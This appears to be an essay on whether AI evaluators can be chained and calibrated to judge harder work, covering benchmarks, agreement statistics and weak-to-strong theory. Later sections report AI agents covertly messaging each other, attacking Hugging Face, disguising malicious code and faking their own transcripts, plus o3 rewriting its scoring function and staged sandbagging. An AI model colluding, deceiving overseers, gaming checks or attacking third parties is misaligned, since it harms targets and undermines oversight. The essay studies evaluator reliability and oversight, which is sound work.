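The headline result is 34.0% on MATH500, slightly above the 33.0% of the best earlier model, which had been trained on problems from every level, but it is much weaker evidence for easy-to-hard evaluation than it looks. Reinforcement learning raised the best solvers' correct answers from 39 to 42 on the 262 problems from levels 4 and 5, and from 105 to 128 on the 238 easier ones. Nearly all the improvement was therefore on the kind of problems people had supplied answers for. Iterative DPO also reached 34.0% without training on any hard questions, so reaching that score did not require the evaluator to judge hard problems.

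Adding the hard questions to iterative DPO lowered the solver's score on hard problems from 42 to 28, which is below its starting score. PPO showed no such drop. Evaluator errors on the hard solutions can't fully explain the drop, because iterative DPO still scored only 32 when the team also supplied the correct answers to the hard questions. Hard questions may just have been poor training material for such a weak solver, even with correct marking.

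The re-ranking results are therefore better evidence that the evaluators generalize, but choosing among many attempts at one problem is easier than what evaluators must do in a chain.

### Choosing the best solution and judging a single one

Sun and colleagues mainly judged their evaluators by how much the solver improved, which is reasonable if the goal is a better solver. But a chain needs accurate verdicts. An evaluator that gives every correct solution a score of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8 will always choose a correct solution when one is available, but it will also give a high score to a wrong solution that it sees on its own. Voting over hundreds of attempts also hides many individual errors, because they tend to cancel out. In our example, model B has to decide whether a single long proof is correct.

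An appendix reports the accuracy of the verdicts. On an even mix of right and wrong solutions to MATH500 problems, where guessing would score 50%, the combined reward model judged 74.4% correctly, the outcome model 71.7% and the process model 63.5%. So an evaluator that misjudges about a quarter of solutions can still be useful for re-ranking, but it would be a poor standard for testing the next evaluator in a chain, because a perfect successor would seem to be wrong about a quarter of the time. The appendix doesn't separate easy problems from hard ones, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell on levels 4 and 5.

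### When judging is easier than producing

Sun and colleagues expected evaluators to generalize better than solvers because judging a solution is often easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. If every task were like this, an evaluator could reliably check work far beyond its own ability.

Factoring is special because an evaluator can quickly check the answer itself. To check an answer like "10 metres", it has to either follow the whole argument or solve the problem again. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that language models often solve the problem again. The researchers tested 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, as both solvers and evaluators on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a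 problem's difficulty by the share of failed attempts across all 15 models, with 64 attempts per model.

Harder problems mainly caused the evaluators to reject correct solutions. An evaluator would sometimes work out its own answer, get it wrong, and then mark down the solution for not matching. On hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections involved an error in the evaluator's own answer. The evaluators' ability to catch wrong solutions had no clear relationship with difficulty.

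Whether evaluators caught wrong solutions depended much more on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A strong solver might overlook a case near the start and then reason consistently from there, so the whole solution looks sound.

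An evaluator that misses 83% of errors is almost useless as a filter. Suppose a solver is right on 80 of 100 problems, and the evaluator accepts all 80 correct solutions and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, compared with 80% without the evaluator.

This is awkward for a chain, because developers will presumably give the hardest work to their strongest solvers. If model B marks short proofs written by a weak model, it may seem good at finding errors but then miss most of those in a strong model's long proofs. The anchor set should therefore contain work from the model that B will judge. But a strong model makes few mistakes on short proofs, so the mathematician may have to mark many of them to find enough wrong ones to test B properly.

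A more capable evaluator is more accurate at some levels of difficulty, but not all. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the evaluator's own problem-solving ability. On hard problems, which the models had solved on 10% to 30% of attempts, accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and barely improved with ability in the other subjects. On hard reasoning problems, the evaluators did worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Michael Krumdick and others that an AI judge's performance depends markedly on whether it can answer the question itself.

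The models used to define difficulty also served as evaluators, so some of this pattern follows from the study design. An evaluator that checks work by solving the problem will struggle on problems chosen because models like it fail them. Today's best models would also find many of these problems easy. The results are still evidence against the idea that evaluators can reliably judge problems well beyond those they can solve, at least when they have no quick way to check the answer.

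### Equally good on easy items, but not on hard ones

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on a different task, deciding whether a response meets one requirement of an instruction, such as a length limit or a tone. The benchmark has 2,034 easy items and 1,452 hard ones. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of the four judges tested on both.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
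|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |

The first two rows matter most for a chain. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b were almost equally accurate on the easy items but 12 percentage points apart on the hard ones. Someone who tested both judges only on easy items would have had no reason to prefer either, and could have chosen the one that was much less accurate on hard items.

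"Hard" has an unusual meaning here, though, because it depends on whether AI judges kept disagreeing about an item. Pan and colleagues had four AI judges mark each response against a full list of requirements, and kept only the requirements on which the judges disagreed. The judges then assessed each of these separately. If they now agreed, the item counted as easy. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed their arguments. The team labeled the item hard if both reviewers reached the same verdict and discarded it otherwise.

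This procedure makes the fall in accuracy look larger. When four judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, at most three can be right, so items chosen for disagreement will produce low scores for those judges and probably for similar ones. The labels are also imperfect. People agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 160 items, so even a judge that always agreed with people would probably score well below 100%. The model o3 scored highest on the hard items, at 84.8%, but it had helped to set the labels. Agreement between o3 and DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three AI judges repeated another evaluator's wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

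None of this easily explains the 12-point difference between two judges that had looked the same on easy items. The benchmark shows that judges with similar scores on an easy set can differ widely on other items, but it does not show how either judge would do on items that people find hard.

A judge's performance also depends on how it is used. On a mixture of easy and hard items, GPT-4.1 scored 63.4% when it marked all the requirements at once without explaining itself, and 82.2% when it considered each requirement separately and wrote out its reasoning first. Dividing the job into smaller parts may therefore remove some apparent limits on what an evaluator can judge.

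### Training the judge alongside the solver

A fixed evaluator may stop being useful as the solver improves. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to avoid this by training the evaluator along with the solver. A challenger model writes increasingly difficult tasks, the solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The challenger and solver started from the same small open model, and the judge started from an existing reward model.

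The judge can't learn much from its own scores, so the team trained it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was made. In some pairs, the solver's answer was expected to be better than the challenger's, since only the solver had practised answering. In others, the solver answered the same task both in one go and in parts, and the answer assembled from the parts was expected to be better.

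The solver improved through all ten rounds of training when its judge kept learning. When the judge was frozen, the solver improved at a similar rate for three rounds, then levelled off, finishing 1.7 percentage points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. If so, a smaller frozen judge should have held the solver back more, but one with 3 billion parameters gave slightly better overall results than one with 8 billion, which makes this explanation less convincing.

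Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside judge, often disagreed with the labels. The answer assembled from parts was labeled as better, but the judge preferred it in only 21% of comparisons in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth. The figure later rose to between 70% and 80%. For pairs that compared the solver with the challenger, agreement with the labels fell from 88% to about 66%, apparently because both models struggled as the tasks got harder. So even labels that follow from a sensible argument need checking, and here the check was itself done by an AI.

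The trained judge did become somewhat more accurate on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models in which a pair is hard when the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on hard pairs and fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on easy ones. Style therefore influenced the judge less, which is useful against a solver that has learned to write well, but the result is little evidence of how well the judge would assess problems that are harder to solve.

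Updating the judge also creates a problem for a chain. If the mathematician tests model A on short proofs and somebody then trains A further, her results describe a model that is no longer in use. She would have to test A again after each round, and the anchor set would have to keep revealing errors as A improved.

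## Calibrating a stronger evaluator on items a trusted one can judge

Before our mathematician lets model A mark medium-length proofs, she needs to know how often A is wrong. Calibration means estimating an evaluator's error rate by comparing its verdicts with trusted ones, and correcting for the errors where possible. For one link of the chain, it takes five steps:

1. She chooses an anchor set of short proofs.
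2. She and A mark the proofs separately, without seeing each other's verdicts.
3. She counts how often the verdicts match.
4. She corrects that figure for her own mistakes, which gives an estimate of A's accuracy.
5. She decides whether A is accurate enough to rely on, and for which proofs.

The result estimates A's accuracy on proofs like those in the anchor set, but doesn't establish whether A is equally accurate on harder ones. Even the estimate for short proofs can be badly wrong if the trusted evaluator and A make the same mistakes.

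### Choosing the anchor set

The anchor set should resemble the work A will mark later as closely as possible while still being work she can judge. It also needs plenty of wrong proofs. If 290 of 300 proofs are correct, an evaluator that accepts everything will be right on 97% of them.

One way to get wrong proofs is to plant the errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes how to do this with chemistry results. A chemist verifies one set of laboratory data, then makes copies that each contain one altered fact. The altered copies show how often an evaluator misses an error, and the verified original shows whether it raises false alarms. The copies should otherwise be identical to the original, because the evaluator might react to differences in wording instead of the error.

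In a small trial in July 2026, Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT the verified data and five altered versions, and asked it to evaluate the results. It identified three of the five errors. It identified the other two after Lavinda wrote, without giving details, that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. Six conversations are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the mathematician should give A the same instructions during calibration that it will get later, because a hint that something is wrong can make A seem better at finding errors than it is without one.

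A model can also notice an error without fully fixing it. In one case the model realised the experiment's scale was wrong, but kept a conclusion about which chemical would run out first, even though it no longer followed at the corrected scale. If A's job includes repairing proofs as well as marking them, she would have to test the repairs separately.

Another advantage of planted errors is that their ground truth doesn't depend on her judgement, so she can have a colleague mix some into her pile and find out how many she misses. But the anchor set then contains only errors that somebody thought to plant. Changing a plus sign to a minus is much easier than inventing the kind of subtle gap that a strong model leaves by accident.

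### Correcting for the trusted evaluator's mistakes

Suppose the mathematician judges 95% of short proofs correctly, and A's verdicts match hers on 93.2%. A's accuracy is probably higher than 93.2%, because some of the disagreements are her mistakes.

Let t be the trusted evaluator's accuracy, s the stronger evaluator's accuracy, and a the share of items on which they agree. With yes-or-no verdicts, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, so that A is no more likely to be wrong on the proofs she gets wrong, then

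a = ts + (1 − t)(1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = (a + t − 1) / (2t − 1)

With t = 0.95 and a = 0.932, this is 0.882/0.9, so A's accuracy is 98%. In 1,000 proofs, she would make 50 mistakes and A would make 20, and they would both be wrong about one proof. That leaves 49 + 19 = 68 disagreements, and A is right in 49 of them.

The correction works even with a much weaker trusted evaluator, such as Sun and colleagues' best reward model, which was 74.4% accurate. The formula would still put a perfect successor's accuracy at 100%, provided the errors were independent. But the estimate is less precise when the trusted evaluator is weaker, because dividing by 2t − 1 magnifies any random error in the agreement rate. The error is multiplied by only 1.1 when the trusted evaluator is 95% accurate, but by about 2 at 74.4% and 5 at 60%. At 50% the trusted evaluator is guessing, so its verdicts can't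 be used to measure another evaluator's accuracy.

The answer also depends on knowing t. If the mathematician is 97% accurate, the same agreement rate implies that A is 96% accurate rather than 98%, which doubles A's estimated error rate. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake A makes. Accepting a wrong proof is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, so she should estimate the two error rates separately.

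### When both make the same mistakes

Now suppose A is right on 93% of the proofs and she is right on 95%, but both are wrong on the same 3%. She alone is wrong on 2% and A alone is wrong on 4%, so they agree on 94%. The formula estimates A's accuracy as (0.94 + 0.95 − 1)/0.9, or 98.9%. A's real error rate is 7%, more than six times the estimated 1.1%. Here the correction makes the estimate worse, since the uncorrected 94% is close to A's real accuracy.

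To see how much this matters in general, let c be the share of items on which both are wrong. Then

s = a + 1 − t − 2c

For the same agreement rate, each percentage point of shared error lowers A's true accuracy by two points. She can't observe c, because a shared mistake looks the same as a shared correct verdict. With 94% agreement and 95% trusted accuracy, c could be anywhere from zero to 5%, which puts A's accuracy anywhere from 99% down to 89%. Assuming independence gives a single value near the top of this range.

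Errors can overlap even if neither evaluator has learned from the other. Suppose half the proofs use induction, and she and A each independently misjudge 10% of those and none of the rest. Each has an overall error rate of 5%, but both are wrong on 0.5% of the batch, twice as much as the formula assumes, because the same proofs are difficult for both. If A learned to mark proofs from her verdicts, the overlap could be much larger. Overlap is also a worry at the next link, where A and B are both language models and may have learned from much of the same text.

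We can sometimes detect shared mistakes from the agreement rate. If errors were independent, even a perfect evaluator would agree with the trusted evaluator only 95% of the time, since she is wrong on the other 5%. Agreement of 97% would give A an impossible accuracy of 102%. So if agreement is higher than the trusted evaluator's own accuracy, by more than chance can explain, the two must be sharing mistakes. The 94% agreement in the example is just low enough to raise no suspicion.

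Having a better judge, or the same mathematician with much more time, review the disagreements would help, but she would still overestimate A's accuracy. Out of 1,000 proofs there would be 60 disagreements, and a careful review would show that A was wrong in 40 of them. She would conclude that A was 96% accurate, missing the 30 other mistakes among the 940 proofs on which they agreed. She would have to recheck some of the proofs they agreed on as well, and a random sample of 100 would turn up about three mistakes.

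### How many items

If two evaluators never disagree on 300 items, their true disagreement rate is probably below about 1%. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n items would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n = 300 and p = 1.0%. When there are no disagreements, dividing 3 by the number of items approximates this limit, so 100 items give a limit of 3%, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 items. Three disagreements in 300 items would raise the limit from 1% to about 2.6%.

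The rule limits how often A disagrees with the trusted verdicts, not how often A is wrong, so it works best when those verdicts are almost perfect. A mathematician who is 95% accurate should disagree with a perfect evaluator on about 15 of 300 items. If she and A never disagreed, it would be reasonable to conclude that A repeats her mistakes.

When some disagreement is normal, the anchor set has to be larger. With 300 proofs and 93.2% agreement, the estimate of 98% has a margin of error of about three points either way. Narrowing that to one point would take about 3,000 proofs, which is a lot for one mathematician to mark. Marking more proofs reduces random sampling error but doesn't remove the effect of shared mistakes on the estimate.

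### Relying on an evaluator only when it is confident

So far the mathematician has had to trust A on every proof or none. She could instead trust only the verdicts A is most confident in. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) describes a method for doing this, called cascaded selective evaluation, with AI judges that choose the better of two responses. A cheap judge evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is above a threshold, its verdict stands; otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

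The researchers set each threshold using a calibration set of pairs that people have judged. They start with a high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it. From that count they calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, using the same reasoning as the rule for 300 items. They then lower the threshold step by step and keep the last value before the limit exceeds what the user will tolerate.

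Suppose the user wants at least 90% agreement with people, with 95% confidence. At one threshold, the judge is confident about 100 calibration pairs and disagrees with people on 3. The upper limit on its disagreement rate is just under 8%, so the threshold can go lower. At the next threshold, the judge is confident about 200 pairs and disagrees on 14. The observed disagreement rate is 7%, but the upper limit is about 11%, which is above the allowed 10%, so the process stops and keeps the earlier threshold.

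The guarantee is that, among the pairs the system judges, its verdicts will match people's at least as often as the user asked, say 90% of the time. It holds only with a probability that the user also chooses, because an unlucky calibration set could give a threshold that is too low.

The method needs a measure of confidence that tracks agreement with people, and the obvious measures don't track it well. On one set of chatbot responses, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was about 22 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. Researchers cut this to under 10 points by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the results, a technique they call simulating annotators. But when they replaced the people's choices with random ones, the error was still only about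 11 points, so most of the improvement seems to have come from varying the prompt.

The table shows results on summaries of online posts, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in that order. All figures are percentages, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Target agreement | Agreement achieved | Pairs judged |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 72.2 | 96.0 |
| 80 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| 90 | 90.9 | 55.7 |
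| 95 | 95.6 | 28.9 |

At the 90% target, the system met its goal in 90.8% of the splits, while GPT-4-turbo judging every pair never met it. The two cheaper judges handled more than half of the pairs that got a verdict, but 44% of the pairs got none. A person can judge those pairs when the task is choosing between summaries. In a chain of evaluators, however, the proofs that A declines to mark are likely to be the difficult ones, and nobody else is available to mark them.

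*Trust or Escalate* calibrates every judge in its cascade, including the strongest, directly against people's verdicts. In the chain, the mathematician checks A, but A's verdicts are the standard for B. *Trust or Escalate* also measures agreement with the majority of people, so its guarantee doesn't rule out mistakes that most people make.

Most importantly for the chain, the guarantee requires new items to come from the same distribution as the calibration items. Suppose 90% of the calibration proofs are short and 10% are long, and A agrees with trusted verdicts on 94% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones. Overall agreement is 90.6%, and will be the same for any future batch with the same mixture. If someone gives A only long proofs, agreement will be 60%, even though the calibration was correct.

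### Linking tests through common questions

Educational testing has a standard way of comparing people who took tests of different difficulty. Suppose 10-year-olds take one mathematics test and 12-year-olds take a harder one. A score of 70% on the first can't be compared directly with 70% on the second, so test designers put some of the same questions in both and use them to link the two scales.

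In the Rasch model, which Kordi and colleagues used to rank questions, only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty therefore changes nothing, so each test's scale has an arbitrary zero point. If the questions common to both tests have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the younger pupils' scale and −0.3 on the older pupils' scale, the scales must differ by 1.5, because the questions are the same. A 12-year-old with an ability of 0.5 on the older pupils' scale then has an ability of 2.0 on the younger pupils' scale.

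The common questions need checking too. Each one gives its own estimate of the shift, and if nine of them give about 1.5 and the tenth gives 0.2, something is wrong with the tenth. Perhaps teachers covered that topic in only one of the years, or the question leaked. Designers usually drop such a question. They also try to make the common questions a small version of the whole test, because a link based only on fraction questions may not work for geometry.

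The mathematician could use both practices. She could compare A's verdicts with hers separately for algebra, geometry and combinatorics, instead of relying on one overall agreement rate, and investigate any area that stands out.

But linking solves an easier problem than the one in a chain of evaluators, because the test designers have the correct answers to every question, including those that only the older pupils see. Linking puts the pupils' scores on one scale but doesn't check the answer key, and the mathematician has no answer key for medium and long proofs. Linking also assumes that a question is about equally hard, relative to the others, for both groups. Kordi and colleagues found only a weak relationship between what people find difficult and what models find difficult, so a single scale for the mathematician and A may not exist.

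### Graders checked against people

Developers already calibrate AI graders against people, usually because expert marking is slow and expensive. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Marking one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours. The team wrote a marking scheme for each paper with one of its original authors, and split it into requirements that an expert could each check in less than 15 minutes. Across all 20 papers there are 8,316 requirements, and an AI judge marks each one as met or not.

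Starace and colleagues tested possible judges by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 and o1 scored 0.84, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random guessing. The team chose o3-mini, which costs about $66 per attempt, and consider it a reasonable stand-in for a person.

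Whether 0.83 is good enough depends on how people use the scores. Each overall mark combines many small verdicts, so some errors cancel out, but fewer than one might expect. Suppose an attempt meets 20% of the requirements, all equally weighted, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time in each direction. It passes 18% of the requirements correctly and another 8% by mistake, for a score of 26%. The errors don't fully cancel because the attempt fails four times as many requirements as it meets. The earlier formula recovers the true score, (0.26 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.20, but only if the judge's error rate on new attempts is the same as on the ones that people marked.

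The split into small requirements is probably the more useful idea for a chain, because it lets a trusted evaluator check parts of something too large to judge whole. The evaluator could still miss a fault like the misused lemma.

In other fields, even experts often disagree. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected work tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, in areas such as law, nursing and engineering. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compared an AI model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

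The five-point gap in agreement may understate the gap in accuracy. If every comparison had one right answer and two possible verdicts, and the experts made independent errors, they would have to be about 82% accurate to agree 71% of the time. The formula then puts the grader at about 75%, which is a gap of more than seven points. These assumptions are crude, because the experts could also call a tie and much of their disagreement may be about taste, but the calculation illustrates how agreement rates between unreliable evaluators make the differences between them look smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

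### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to send one another messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited outside investigators, two from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation). Their investigation, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is one of the best-documented cases of people relying on AI evaluators whose work they could not fully check.

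The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. This analysis was hard to check because the reports were long and confusing, and a message or line of reasoning meant little without its context. METR says the investigators had to defer substantially to these analysis agents.

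The investigators caught several errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one attacker had sent malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

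One check came close to measuring an error rate, which can't be estimated from errors that somebody happens to notice. Early on, the investigators had an agent trace a random sample of messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It traced three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six, so the first search had missed at least half of the traceable messages. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but nobody would have known about the misses without a second search of the same messages.

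Most of the other checks couldn't reveal misses, because the investigators mainly read passages that an agent had picked out for them. If an agent flags 50 passages as deceptive and a person reads all 50, the person learns how many were false alarms but not how much deception the agent missed. For example, a search for agents that had faked parts of their own transcripts found 96 cases but missed at least one that the investigators already knew about, so 96 is a minimum. To estimate the misses, someone has to read a random sample of what the evaluator did not flag, and the sample has to be large if misses are rare.

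The investigators' largest test shows why a big anchor set can still mislead. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the investigators found moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden time, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

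But the known times came in clusters, so a hidden one usually had another close by. The test therefore gave little information about long stretches without known times, where METR thinks some estimates could be wrong by hours. The largest error in the test was about nine hours. The test was most informative where the truth was easiest to find, and another 139,000 cases of the same kind would not have changed that. An anchor set of proofs chosen because they are convenient for the mathematician to mark would have the same weakness.

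The team then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, ten of which lay between known times. The estimates for those ten were all accurate to within a few minutes. By the same reasoning as the rule for 300 items, ten successes rule out only a failure rate above about 26%. Even so, the team probably learned more about the gaps from those ten cases than from the 139,000.

### How much AI auditors catch

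Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how reliably AI models detect AI misbehaviour, which the investigators had had to take on trust. They used an earlier METR collection of transcripts that human reviewers had labeled for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability). They had several AI models look for the same behaviour and compared the results with the human labels.

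The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging when they wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts. Catching more of the misbehaviour meant accepting more false alarms. Every model caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. Most of the sandbagging was staged. People had told a model to do badly and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so these examples share the weakness of planted errors. Two of the newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have worked, but Hall and Thompson wanted to keep METR's original.

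When a behaviour is rare, even a 5% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor catches 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 others, so people have to read 575 transcripts to find the 80. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

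The second half of that conclusion holds for common behaviour but is doubtful for rare behaviour. We can estimate the true share by correcting for the auditor's errors, much as we did for the mathematician's:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) gives the correct share of sandbagging transcripts, 1%. But if the false-positive rate on the new transcripts is really 4%, the auditor flags 4.76%, and the formula, still using 5%, gives a share below zero. If 20% of the transcripts had contained sandbagging, the same mistake would have lowered the estimate only from 20% to 19%. An auditor can therefore measure rare misbehaviour only if people know very precisely its false-positive rate on transcripts like the ones it is auditing.

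## When agreement on easy items says something about hard ones

Suppose the mathematician has marked hundreds of short proofs, corrected for her own mistakes and found that model A is wrong on 2% of them. Before she can rely on A for medium-length proofs, she needs the transfer assumption: that an evaluator's reliability on the anchor set tells us its reliability on harder items. In symbols,

error on hard items ≤ error on anchor items + d

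where d is a margin that she has to know in advance. If d is one percentage point, she can expect A to be wrong on at most 3% of medium proofs. If d could be anything, the 2% is no guide to them at all.

### Why the anchor set can't establish this

An evaluator A* could give the same verdict as A on every proof of up to five pages and the opposite verdict on every longer one. If no proof in the anchor set is longer than five pages, A and A* have the same agreement rate with the mathematician and the same estimated accuracy. But if A judges 98% of the longer proofs correctly, A* judges only 2% of them correctly. Marking another 10,000 short proofs wouldn't distinguish the two evaluators, because they would agree on those too.

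A* is a silly evaluator, but a more plausible one, such as an evaluator that overlooks misused lemmas, causes the same problem.

The verdicts on long proofs don't solve the problem either, because if the mathematician has both evaluators, she can see that they disagree but not which one is right. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a similar result for weak supervisors whose labels train a student model. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical, and only the correct labels differ. The student is worse than its supervisor in one situation and better in the other. Without correct labels, no method can do better than a coin flip in both situations at telling whether the student is better or worse.

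A fairly small number of correct labels can fix this. The number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on how complex the student is. But Li and Cai draw those labels from the whole range of items, and the mathematician has no labels for the hard ones.

So we need some other reason to expect A rather than A*. Training favours some of the evaluators that fit the anchor set over others, and it may favour those that stay correct on harder items. This might happen because the model has already learned a general concept of correctness, or because easy and hard items have enough in common. Even if it doesn't, the step up in difficulty might be too small for much to change.

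### A sense of correctness the model already has

Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so if they raise its accuracy on college questions, the model must already have had most of the knowledge. Getting a model to use knowledge it already has is called elicitation. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may elicit knowledge by encouraging the model to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which would work the same way for easy and hard statements.

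This would help a chain of evaluators a great deal. The mathematician's verdicts on short proofs would only have to point A to a distinction it already makes, and there would be little reason to expect that distinction to reverse after page five.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) looked for such a representation inside models. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high.

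The team then trained probes on the model's internal activity, using the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the model's own answers were unreliable. The score was the chance that a probe ranked a random true item above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The best method for training a probe on easy questions scored 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions, so the easy-trained probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the training questions covered every difficulty and only the name changed, the best method recovered 89%. Restricting the probes to easy questions therefore reduced recovery moderately.

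The method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. The experiment also made elicitation easier, because fine-tuning had trained the models on correct answers in Alice's name, which developers can't do for questions nobody can answer.

The most useful result for a chain, though a less encouraging one, is that probes which did equally well on Alice's easy questions could do very differently on Bob's hard ones, much like A and A*. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. Probes on the network's middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output.

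Mallen and colleagues dealt with this by using the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. Applying this rule requires only easy labels, but they adopted it because middle layers had transferred better in experiments where the answers were known.

Contrast consistent search, a method that hardly uses labels, was more predictable. It looks for a pattern of activity that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about one. Its accuracy on easy questions predicted its accuracy on hard ones well, which is what a chain needs, but it recovered only 54% of the gap. Training it on all the questions, including the hard ones, lowered that to 15%.

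The mathematician can test parts of the elicitation explanation in advance. If A becomes a good marker after ten examples and barely improves with a thousand more, it was probably using an ability it already had. If it keeps improving, it may be learning habits that work only on short proofs.

She can also check whether A judges correctness or just predicts her opinion. The two match wherever she is right, so she needs to test A on proofs she got wrong, such as ones with planted errors that she missed. An evaluator that imitates her will miss the same errors. A could still pass this test by relying on some other feature that goes with correctness on short proofs but not on long ones. She also can't measure whether A knows enough to judge long proofs, and elicitation can't give a model knowledge it doesn't have.

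### Items with both easy and hard clues

A model can also learn to judge hard items from easy ones if the two have clues in common. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses film reviews as an example. A crude teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. It gives no label if the counts are equal.

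Suppose a review calls a film incredible and says it kept the writer on the edge of their seat. The teacher labels the review positive only because it contains the word "incredible". A capable student can also learn that "on the edge of my seat" is a sign of a positive review, and then judge reviews that contain neither of the two words the teacher looks for.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) distinguish easy clues, which both the weak and the strong model can use, from hard clues, which only the strong model can use. They define overlap density as the share of items with both kinds of clue. The weak model labels these items correctly because of their easy clues, and the strong model learns the hard clues from those labels.

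The main theorem bounds the student's error on items with only hard clues. The student can beat its teacher on these items if enough of them resemble correctly labeled items with both easy and hard clues, if it mostly agrees with the teacher on the items with both, and if it gives similar items the same verdict.

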